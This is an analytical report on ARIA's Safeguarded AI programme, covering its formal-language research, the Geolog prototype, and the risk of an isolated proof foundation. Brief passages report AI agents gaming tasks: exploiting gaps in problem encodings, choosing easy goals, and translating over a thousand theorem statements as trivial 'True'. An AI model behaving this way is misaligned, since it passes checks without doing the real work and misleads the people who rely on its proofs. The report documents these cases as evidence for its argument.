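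Lean with ordinary tools therefore already provides the most important protection, and for a clinic with a few engineers it would probably be enough. The case for a new system depends on scale. If 1,000 agents each propose a change every ten minutes, 100 changes arrive every minute. If each check takes a minute, a queue that handles changes one at a time would fall further and further behind. It could test changes in batches, but one bad change makes the whole batch fail, and the software then has to find the bad one. A database that records which proofs depend on the battery's failure rate could check unrelated changes in parallel and process only the conflicting ones in sequence. Such a database could still use Lean to check the proofs, as the programme intends for Kolm.

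## Turning 22 research projects into one language

The work on credal sets, double categories, certificates and version control comes from different research groups, each with its own notation and assumptions. Someone has to combine it before the software teams can implement a single language. ARIA planned two phases, in which many teams would each solve part of the problem and then a single lead author would write a "dissertation-length definition" for the rest of the programme to use.

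### Many partial solutions and one author

ARIA told applicants in 2024 not to propose a complete language, because it expected a cohesive one to emerge from the partial solutions. It set aside up to £3.5 million for the first phase, which ran to September 2025. This is an average of at most about £159,000 for each of the 22 projects it now lists. ARIA estimated £1.9 million for the second phase, to September 2026, so it planned from the start to spend less on theory while the lead author was writing. Existing teams had to reapply to continue.

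The software budget was much larger. In its 2025 call, ARIA offered £14.2 million for three to six teams, with 27 months for the backend and 30 for the interfaces. Each team faces a "go/no-go" review after 12 months. By then, the backend teams must have worked out with the theorists what the software has to do, but they don't need to have working software.

ARIA also wanted the theory teams to build on each other's results, and planned to survey all the programme's researchers confidentially twice a year. For each team, ARIA would consider whether other teams use its results, whether it uses theirs, how its peers rate its willingness to collaborate, and whether anyone outside the programme is excited about its work. These measures are meant to approximate the team's *Shapley value*, a way of dividing credit for a joint result.

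Suppose the language needs a theory of joining and a theory of uncertainty. Project A works on joining, while B and C have rival theories of uncertainty, either of which would do. The projects finish in a random order, and the one that completes the language gets all the credit. A completes it in four of the six possible orders, and B and C in one each, so the Shapley value of A is 2/3 and those of B and C are 1/6 each. B may be excellent research, but its value is low because C could replace it.

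The 22 projects can be combined in more than four million ways, and nobody knows how valuable each combination would be, so ARIA has to rely on people's opinions. The survey probably favours teams whose results are useful quickly. Because it is confidential, outsiders can judge collaboration only from publications. These do show some collaboration. For example, Sarkis and Zanasi used Liell-Cock and Staton's named unknowns in their diagrams, and Capucci and Myers co-wrote their work on safety contracts although they lead separate projects.

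### What the projects contribute

The 22 projects fall into roughly six groups. ARIA's project list labels 15 of them "active" and seven "closed".

| Contribution | Leads of active projects | Leads of closed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Representing uncertainty | Staton | Kammar; Kosoy; Zanasi |
| Modelling and joining systems | Calinescu; Hadzihasanovic; Kavvos; Myers | Yoshida |
| Comparing and simplifying models | Bonchi; Rosas | – |
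| Stating and proving requirements | Capucci; Komendantskaya and Atkey; Rajani and Orchard; Sobociński | Silva |
| Certificates and automated checking | Abate; Giacobbe | Gogioso |
| Mathematical and conceptual foundations | Corfield; Gambino | Master and Mihejevs |

Some projects would meet practical needs at the clinic. According to ARIA's descriptions, Radu Calinescu's group in York wants a framework for random systems that can also learn from data. This would help engineers use outage records to narrow the grid's failure range. Nobuko Yoshida's group in Oxford planned a type system that makes components follow an agreed protocol when they exchange messages, as the clinic's switch and battery controller must. Fernando Rosas, in Sussex, studies which variables a model can leave out without spoiling its predictions.

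Other projects overlap. Capucci, Sobociński, and the team of Komendantskaya and Atkey are all developing logics for specifications. Such overlap is reasonable at an exploratory stage, when nobody knows which approach will work. ARIA also let teams change course. Alex Kavvos's project began as a study of a logic in which changes of state carry evidence, and its title is now *Event Structures as World Models*.

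ARIA labels three of the four projects on uncertainty as closed, although Dalrymple had called ranges of probabilities the most critical feature to model. ARIA may not update these labels often, since they were the same in its lists of November 2025 and August 2026.

The projects are hard to combine even when they seem to agree. Suppose two engineers both write that the clinic's grid fails in any hour with a probability in [0.01, 0.03]. One uses a single named unknown for the whole day, so the probability is the same in every hour. The other follows the supermartingale certificate, which lets the probability change from hour to hour. Both want to know how likely the grid is to fail in one hour and work in the next, which would make the clinic switch over twice. The probability of this is at most 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 for the first engineer and 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0297 for the second.

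A limit of 0.0295 therefore holds in one model and fails in the other, although both contain the same interval. The lead author has to choose one meaning or provide notation for both. Any of the 231 pairs among the 22 projects could have a hidden mismatch like this.

### A smaller plan

The lead author was to be David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK, the British branch of the Topos Institute. The mathematician John Baez, who follows the programme from outside, reported in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that Myers had the "huge job" of integrating all the formalisms. Baez wrote this on 20 November, while about 60 people from the programme were meeting in Edinburgh. He added that Dalrymple had recently changed the plan, so that all but a few teams were no longer part of the main project and could work on whatever they liked.

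Three parts remained:

- a "categorical core", which is software for programming with concepts from category theory, built by Amar Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others;
- the *double operadic theory of systems* (DOTS), Libkind and Myers's framework for joining and comparing systems;
- example applications, including one by Jade Master on coloured Petri nets, whose tokens carry data.

Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole setup by September 2026. The plan still included a dissertation-length definition, but now with several authors and far fewer theories to combine.

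Baez's account is second-hand, and he apologised in advance for errors and omissions. It fits with *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025), which had put DOTS at the centre of the programme's approach nine months earlier. It is also compatible with ARIA labelling 15 projects "active", since a team can keep its grant without contributing to the shared definition. Master's own project is labelled "closed", so that label doesn't mean that a project's researchers have left the programme.

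The smaller plan gives up some of what made the programme distinctive. In an August 2025 comment on Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), Capucci wrote that much of the theorists' work was combining existing things, such as methods for checking models, rules for composition, probabilistic languages and program verification. He said the innovation was mostly in doing it all at once.

Even so, the decision was probably right, because the backend teams need a definition they can implement, and 22 formalisms would have taken years to reconcile. The main worry is how the language will handle uncertainty, since none of the three parts in Baez's account is specifically about imprecise probability. If the thesis leaves imprecise probability out, users could describe the clinic's wiring in the new language but not the bound on its blackouts.

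### More money and a wider scope

ARIA had also planned to award a single £18 million grant for machine learning, with applications due on 1 October 2025. The winner would have trained specialised AI models to write world models and find proofs. In an ARIA interview published that November, Dalrymple explained why ARIA cancelled the grant. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and it seemed likely that no applicant would be worth funding. When Dalrymple mentioned this shortly before the deadline, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. The chief executive agreed, and ARIA moved the money to the tools.

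The £18 million, more than five times the theory teams' first-year budget, came with a wider task. The tools had been meant for controllers of physical systems such as power grids, but Dalrymple now also wanted them to cover software, computer chips, groups of AI agents and more informal knowledge. The leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

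Ammann, who took over as director in 2026, had helped run the programme from the beginning, and Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser. According to ARIA's programme page, the theory and software teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives. ARIA dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The applications were originally meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA concluded that events had disproved its earlier view that companies might not make dangerous AI systems openly available.

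Ammann's May 2026 thesis keeps the aim of a reference definition and adds a library of results about composition. It also reports that the tooling area is fully funded.

The turn to cybersecurity makes it easier to show results soon, but it is a poor test of the language. A typical claim about a firewall is that no unsigned message ever reaches the control network. People can already state and prove such claims in Lean, without credal sets or differential equations. A verified firewall would be valuable in itself, but it would be little evidence that the new language can handle the clinic.

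### Geolog

Geolog is the software closest to a common language. Lynch, whom Baez had named as one of the builders of the categorical core, presented it in April 2026. *An introduction to the geolog project* (Lynch, 2026) describes it as the work of several ARIA researchers, with ambitious goals and some controversial theses.

Geolog combines a database with *geometric logic*, whose rules have the form "if these facts hold, then those facts hold". Both sides of a rule can use "and", "or" and "there exists", but neither can use "not". A rule for the clinic might be that if $x$ is a ventilator, then there exists a battery that supplies $x$. A modeller forbids something by writing a rule that derives a contradiction from it.

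An early prototype, geolog-zeta, checks such a rule with two queries. One lists all the ventilators, and the other lists those that have a battery. The clinic obeys the rule if every ventilator on the first list is also on the second.

Geolog can also use rules to derive new facts, a procedure database researchers call the *chase*. For example, two rules are enough to find every path through the clinic's wiring: each point has a path to itself, and if there is a path from $a$ to $b$ and a wire from $b$ to $c$, there is a path from $a$ to $c$. A third rule can then forbid a path from the power line to a ventilator. That rule would catch the lightning surge that neither of two separate wiring maps shows.

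The same procedure would be dangerous for the rule about batteries. If a ventilator has no battery, the chase satisfies the rule by adding one to the model, although the real ventilator still has none. The battery rule therefore has to be used for checking the model, not for deriving facts. The developers discussed marking each rule for one use or the other at a meeting on 21 April 2026, according to notes published by Obsidian Systems (2026), a software company involved in the work.

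Obsidian Systems' *Geolog Project Notes* (2026) describe version 0.1.0 of the prototype. It can store models, record their history much as Git does, derive facts and search for models that obey a set of rules. It has about 30,000 lines of code and 30 example files, including some on Petri nets. Obsidian Systems called it a research and educational tool with toy examples, unsuitable for production.

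At the April meeting, the developers were still deciding basic questions, including how Geolog should handle proofs in other logics. Their example was a program that computes $(a+b)\times c$, with a proof that the result is not negative if no input is negative. In a *deep embedding*, the formulas and proof steps are entries in the database, and Geolog checks that each step follows an allowed rule. In a *shallow embedding*, "not negative" is a property in Geolog's own logic, so Geolog can reason about it directly.

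Dalrymple argued for trying a deep embedding because it works for any logic, and the notes cite certificates from SMT solvers as a case that needs this flexibility. Lynch preferred to extend Geolog itself, for example to do more with real numbers. A deep embedding loses much of the speed that geometric logic offers. Edits are also a problem, because a rewritten formula is a new entry and the old proofs don't apply to it.

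The clinic's needs partly support both views. Its 96 comparisons could be supplied as SMT certificates, which favours Dalrymple's approach, but they involve real numbers, which Lynch wants Geolog to handle directly. If Geolog mainly stores and checks proofs from other logics, its advantage over Lean would have to come from its database.

How to merge two versions was also an open question. The developers considered a merge that keeps as much of both as possible without breaking a rule. They noted that such a merge always exists but may not be unique. For example, the clinic's battery and grid edits are safe separately but not together, so the software could keep either one. The rules don't determine which, so a person or an agreed policy has to decide.

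The project was still at an early stage, and the tasks agreed at the end of the meeting included a web page where people could try Geolog, a language for entering data and queries, and formats for storing data on disk. Nobody had yet taken on another task, writing a translator from a simple programming language into Geolog.

### The position in December 2026

The 300-page thesis was due in September 2026. A web search found no published version, though a preprint or a draft shared only within the programme may exist. The main published part is Libkind and Myers's 2025 account of DOTS, which does not define a complete language.

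The results of the backend review are not public either, and ARIA's programme page in early December didn't list the teams that passed. If the teams started in June 2025 as planned, their reviews fell around June 2026, three months before the thesis was due. They would have had to show that they understood the requirements of a language that was still being defined.

Several programs already run, including CatColab, the Geolog prototype, Petrinaut (a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets from the company HASH) and alifib (an experimental programming language and proof assistant in which programs are diagrams). These tools are separate, but the April notes from Obsidian Systems include a plan to replace Petrinaut's file format with Geolog, which would be a useful first step towards joining them.

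The most developed models use Petri nets. The programme's notebook, published by Ink & Switch, presents an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory as *stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets*. In these nets, tokens carry data that can change continuously, and events can happen at random times. For example, a token could represent a battery and carry its charge, which falls while the token is in the place "on battery power". This formalism could describe a good part of the clinic, so in the short term it may be a more practical common language than a framework for every kind of model.

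HASH, which leads the programme's work on interfaces, reports that it is developing and testing tools with companies in chemicals and biopharmaceuticals. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. HASH still hopes to add probabilistic safety proofs to its platform.

Other application teams had to start work before the new language was ready. ARIA funded nine of them in the first round, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the two Oxford projects uses the existing tool PRISM to analyse AI systems that manage business processes. None of the applications described so far combines a model in the common language with a certificate that the backend has checked.

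The cybersecurity projects may not fill this gap. ARIA is now accepting further proposals on a rolling basis, for software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system. ARIA doesn't mention the new language in its summary of the call, so a team could presumably write all its proofs in Lean.

On the original schedule, the backend contracts end in about nine months, around September 2027, shortly before the programme itself. By then, the theorists have to publish a definition that covers ranges of probabilities as well as joining. The backend teams have to implement it, connect it to proof checkers and build storage that rejects unsafe edits. Someone also has to choose between reasonable alternatives for what the language should mean, such as the two readings of [0.01, 0.03]. If the definition comes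 late, the backend developers will have to make these choices themselves, as they began to do in April when they discussed which rules Geolog should check and which it should use to add facts.

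## The risk of isolated foundations and how to reduce it

ARIA's teams could finish the language on time and still find that hardly anyone adopts it. A formal language becomes *isolated* when it has so few users, and so few connections to other systems, that every project in it starts almost from nothing. A funder can look for five signs:

- Few people outside the programme use the language.
- Its users have to prove theorems again that other libraries already contain.
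- Few experts have examined its checker and its basic definitions.
- AI models have little text in the language to learn from.
- Nobody is ready to maintain it when the funding ends.

These problems make one another worse. AI companies have little reason to train models on a language without users, and engineers have little reason to adopt a language that their AI tools handle badly. Isolation also limits the value of a correct proof, which, as Ammann points out, depends on who is willing to act on it. If the clinic's regulator and insurer can't read the language, a valid certificate for the backup battery may not change their decisions.

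### How three proof systems fared

Megalodon is a proof checker for set theory. Its creator, Chad Brown, also wrote its core library, which covers basic set theory and the surreal numbers, a number system that contains the real numbers. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes a project that connected an AI model to Megalodon in November 2025. The AI had to build general topology, a standard university subject, on top of that core, although Mathlib already had many of the theorems. Megalodon's checker was fast enough for an AI model to use continuously, so the library probably stayed small because it never had a large community of mathematicians adding to it, rather than because of poor engineering.

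Lean did attract such a community. According to Lean's developers, Leonardo de Moura started the project in 2013, chose the classical logic that most mathematicians use, and worked with Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University on a mathematical library. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician who still had doubts about one of his own theorems, challenged people to formalise it. Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof in Lean, with only minor corrections. Lean now has more than 250,000 installations in code editors, and more than 9,000 repositories on GitHub depend on it.

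The community also helped Lean survive a change that might have ended a smaller system. Lean 4 could not run code written for Lean 3, so volunteers ported about a million lines of Mathlib to the new version by mid-2023.

Dedukti has survived in another way, as a language for writing down the rules of other proof systems so that programs can carry proofs from one system to another. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (2026) describes one such route, from the proof assistant HOL Light to Rocq. Each system defines the real numbers for itself, so a simple translation produces theorems about a second copy of the real numbers, which Rocq's users can't combine with the theorems they already have. About 8,000 lines of Rocq now prove that this copy, and similar copies of integers, lists and other data, match Rocq's own versions. The connection has increased the time needed to check HOL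 Light's basic library from 10 minutes to 50, and checking its library on functions of several variables takes days.

Lean grew because mathematicians wanted to extend its shared library, and it took ten years to get its own organisation, whereas ARIA's programme lasts about three and a half years. Dedukti stayed useful without persuading anyone to switch to it, and ARIA could follow that example through its planned connections to Lean and other checkers. Each connection would need more than file conversion, because someone would have to prove that the new language's probabilities and histories match those in the other system, such as Lean's Mathlib.

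### Users and maintainers after 2027

ARIA's main safeguard is its licensing policy. Work in the theory and software areas is open source or permissively licensed by default, so if the original developers leave, anyone may copy the software and continue developing it, though the licence doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

Ammann is counting on outside researchers and companies to produce the most important applications after the programme ends. So far, even ARIA's own applications provide few users for the common language, since one Oxford team works with PRISM and the cybersecurity teams may write their proofs in Lean. The most likely early users are people who want to draw and simulate models in CatColab or Petrinaut, but they would count as users of the language only if those tools stored their models in it.

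Maintenance matters because the systems stay in use after the grants end. Suppose the clinic replaces its battery in 2032, and the checker no longer runs on current computers. The old certificate doesn't cover the new battery, and the engineers can't check a new certificate.

Ammann lists maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors as matters ARIA still has to work out. Lean's developers have had a nonprofit since August 2023, and it employs 20 engineers. ARIA's language could start with fewer. Five engineers at an assumed £120,000 each would cost £600,000 a year, a thirtieth of the £18 million ARIA moved into its tools. But the tooling area's money is already allocated, so a university, a company or a new grant would probably have to pay.

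The same budget should cover teaching materials. ARIA offered in 2024 to pay for videos and tutorials, but these help newcomers only while they match the current version of the language.

### The falling cost of proving theorems again

A new foundation starts without theorems, and in 2024 that was a strong reason to avoid one. Building a library of theorems has since become much cheaper. Urban reports that AI wrote about 130,000 lines of topology for Megalodon in two weeks, following a standard textbook by James Munkres and using a subscription that cost about $100. Urysohn's lemma took 3,000 lines, and the Tietze extension theorem took more than 10,000.

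About two months later, Urban and several colleagues had an AI model formalise the same material in Isabelle/HOL. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports 85,472 lines and 806 results after 24 active days, covering all 39 sections of the book with no gaps. About 83 per cent of the interaction ran automatically. People stepped in mainly to correct the model's bad habits, such as picking easy goals and leaving hard ones.

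ARIA's certificates need different mathematics, including the theorem about supermartingales and the construction of probabilities over infinite histories. These are more advanced than an introductory topology course, but AI agents could probably rebuild them in weeks or months, at little cost. Rebuilding them would still leave two versions of every theorem, with different names and slightly different definitions. Engineers would need an alignment like the one between HOL Light and Rocq before they could use both versions in one proof.

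### Experts who can read the definitions

Lean's independent kernels help catch bugs in the checker. A more common problem is that the checker works but the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it does, and only readers who know the language can notice this.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Within a month, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the one in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A rival team also used Lean, as *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes, so the two teams could read each other's formal work.

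The clinic's written safety case might set a daily limit on blackouts while the formal specification sets an hourly one. In a language with 50 expert readers, a mismatch like this could go unnoticed for years.

ARIA's support for several proof formats reduces part of this risk. An engineer can send the clinic's 96 numerical comparisons to an SMT proof checker that people outside the programme already use. But the definitions that connect those comparisons to blackouts remain in the new language. Outside reviewers should therefore concentrate on that small core, especially the rules for probability, named unknowns and joining systems. A determined expert could read the planned 300-page definition, but at that length could still miss mistakes.

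### How well AI models handle unfamiliar languages

AI models are now extremely capable in Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation, unless P = NP. The proof has a Lean version. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that nobody appeared to have understood the proof yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the written paper impossible to read without AI help. The Lean version gave people good reason to believe the result before they could follow the argument, and ARIA hopes certificates will do the same for engineers.

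Pure mathematics is a favourable case for AI because Mathlib covers so much of it. *CAM-Bench* (2026) tests AI models on computational and applied mathematics in Lean, which is closer to what ARIA needs. GPT-5.4 proved 44 per cent of the problems when it could respond to Lean's error messages and try again. The best system without this feedback reached 19.67 per cent, even with 32 attempts at each problem. Later models will presumably do better.

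ARIA expects the same models to cope with a language they have hardly seen, and plans to release the tools openly so that AI companies can train models on them. A proof checker makes this training easier, because a model can practise on problems and learn from whether the checker accepts its proofs, without needing a large stock of human-written examples.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested AI models on deliberately strange programming languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Shakespeare, whose programs look like play scripts. The leading models solved all 80 problems in Python but at most 11 per cent in the strange languages, even with documentation and up to five rounds of feedback.

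A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models the tools of a working programmer. They could edit files, run programs as often as they liked, and keep useful code from one problem to the next. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the results changed completely:

| Language | Best score with limited feedback | Score with full tools |
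|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |

Weaker models gained much less. Across the four languages, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9 per cent and Kimi K2.5 only 11.3.

The best models often wrote Python programs to generate code in the strange language instead of writing it directly. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. Some weaker models could use the method when given working code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems on its own and 64 with a small library of Python helpers, but written advice left it at 12.

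ARIA should therefore publish a well-tested library in a familiar programming language alongside its tutorials. However, such a library could make models harder for people to audit. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed, and then generated one from Python that worked but was 24,500 bytes long. If AI agents produce the clinic's model in this way, auditors may prefer to read the Python, and ARIA's language would lose much of its purpose as a shared text for people and machines.

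Evidence from proof assistants also supports ARIA's expectation. Working in Rocq, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) notes that Rocq has had far less attention from AI developers than Lean. The work also revealed that agents can exploit gaps in a problem's encoding, and an agent could exploit a careless definition of "harmed" in the same way.

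Rocq is decades old, though, and has plenty of public code. A language that changes every month is harder for models to write, because the few examples online soon go out of date. Lean had this problem in 2024 and 2025, when models often mixed up old and new versions. The problem eased as Lean 4 settled and the models improved. This is one more reason for ARIA to freeze a small core of the language early.

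### Using AI to translate libraries

If AI could reliably translate proofs between systems, isolation would matter much less, but the first measurements were discouraging. *ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested five models on translating between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, with one attempt per file and no tools. The best model, GPT-5.5, translated 10.5 per cent of the proof files. It translated 29.7 per cent of files that contained all their own definitions, but only 5.2 per cent of those from real libraries. Whether two systems shared a logical foundation made little difference. The main difficulty was that proofs rely on library theorems that have a different name or form in the other system, or don't exist there.

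The translated statements could also be wrong. Wu and colleagues automatically tested whether 322 statements that Lean had accepted were equivalent to the correct versions. The test confirmed this for only 54 per cent, though it is limited and some of the others may be equivalent too. In 16 cases, it showed that the correct statement implied the translated one but could not show the reverse, which suggests that the translation was weaker. The clinic's limit would be weakened in this way if "at most 0.002" became "at most 0.02".

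Agents with tools have since done far better. CompCert, a compiler that turns C code into machine code, comes with a Rocq proof that the machine code behaves as the C code should. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, moved CompCert's core to Lean in about six weeks. One expert directed many AI agents, which translated 149,038 lines of Rocq and completed all 4,908 proof obligations. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction.

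The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. Other agents then compared the translations with the originals. Their first audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had been translated as "True", which is trivial to prove and unrelated to compilers. Even so, Lean had accepted the files. Reviewing and repairing the translations used about 59 per cent of the recorded computation, measured in tokens.

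Some differences between the logics required new designs. CompCert represents the events of a program that runs forever as a type of infinite data that Lean 4.33 does not support. The agents replaced it with a function that gives the event at each position, and proved that the arguments about infinite behaviour still worked. ARIA's models of systems that never stop could need similar changes.

Wang and colleagues have not formally proved that the two versions are equivalent, but they tested both on more than 18,000 programs, and the results matched at every stage they compared. ARIA could test a translation of the clinic's model similarly, by running both versions on the same outages. This would catch many errors in the model but not a weakened safety claim, because a safety claim can't be executed.

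The move to Lean was partly meant to make the compiler easier for AI agents to improve. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours each on the Lean and Rocq versions to make the compiled programs faster. Programs compiled with the improved Lean version ran in 11.7 per cent less time than with the original CompCert, and those compiled with the improved Rocq version ran in 2.3 per cent less. The agent also completed 106 candidate versions in Lean and 40 in Rocq. Each system had only one trial, and part of the speed difference existed before the agent started, so this is weak evidence about the size of Lean's advantage. Still, if agents work less well even in Rocq, the disadvantage may be larger in a language that is only a year old.

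### Does cheap formalisation favour Mathlib or a new language?

Supporters of Mathlib can cite Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, in which dozens of Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Building on Mathlib's definitions and results, the agents wrote 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib contains, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems used in the final proof. If agents can add this much number theory so quickly, the gaps in Mathlib's treatment of random processes are an even weaker reason to start elsewhere than they were in 2024.

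Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, says the results are robust enough for others to build on. But finishing a proof does not necessarily improve the library. Buzzard is still adding the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, where human maintainers review definitions that have to suit many later users.

The same agents also make a new language less risky. They can rebuild the theorems it lacks, as they did in Megalodon, and they can help its users switch to another language. If ARIA's language lost its maintainers in 2029, a team might move its models and proofs to Lean in weeks, as Wang and colleagues did with CompCert. The team would need an exact published definition of ARIA's language.

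Easier proofs help both sides, so they don't settle the choice between them. They do make repeated theorems and unfamiliar syntax much smaller problems than they were when ARIA opened its theory call in 2024. Most of the remaining work falls to people, who have to agree on definitions, review and teach them, and maintain the software. A second foundation divides the few experts who can do this. AI agents can take over some of the review when there is an original to compare with, as there was for CompCert. The clinic's first model has no formal original, so reviewers can compare it only with the real clinic and the engineers' knowledge of it.

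### Tests for a funder

A funder could test for each sign before the money runs out.

| Sign | Test | Result that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Few outside users | Ask three organisations without ARIA funding to model a system of their own from the public documentation | None finishes without help from the programme |
| Repeated theorems | List the general theorems behind the clinic's certificate and the source of each proof | Most are new copies of theorems in Mathlib, with no proof that the definitions match |
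| Little expert review | Hide 20 errors in definitions and specifications, and pay outside experts to find them | The experts miss more than a few |
| Little text for AI | Give new general-purpose models the same tasks in ARIA's language and in Lean | Success is much lower in ARIA's language, or the cost several times higher |
| No maintainer | Have the programme's developers step back for three months | Nobody else fixes a bug or publishes a release |

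The AI test needs private tasks, since AI systems may have seen public ones in training. It should also record whether a human auditor can read the models the agents write. A public contest would also be useful, because it would encourage companies to practise. Lean has a leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, where the top system, Axiom Prover, has solved 264.

A further test would check whether users could move their work out of the language. An independent team would translate the clinic's model, specification and certificate into Lean, using only the language's published definition. An expert who hadn't seen the translation being done would then explain in plain English what the Lean theorem claims about blackouts, and the clinic's engineers would compare that explanation with what they meant. If the two agreed, users could keep their results even if the language failed.

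ARIA should run these tests by spring 2027. The backend teams' contracts end around September of that year, and after that there may be nobody left to fix any problems the tests reveal.
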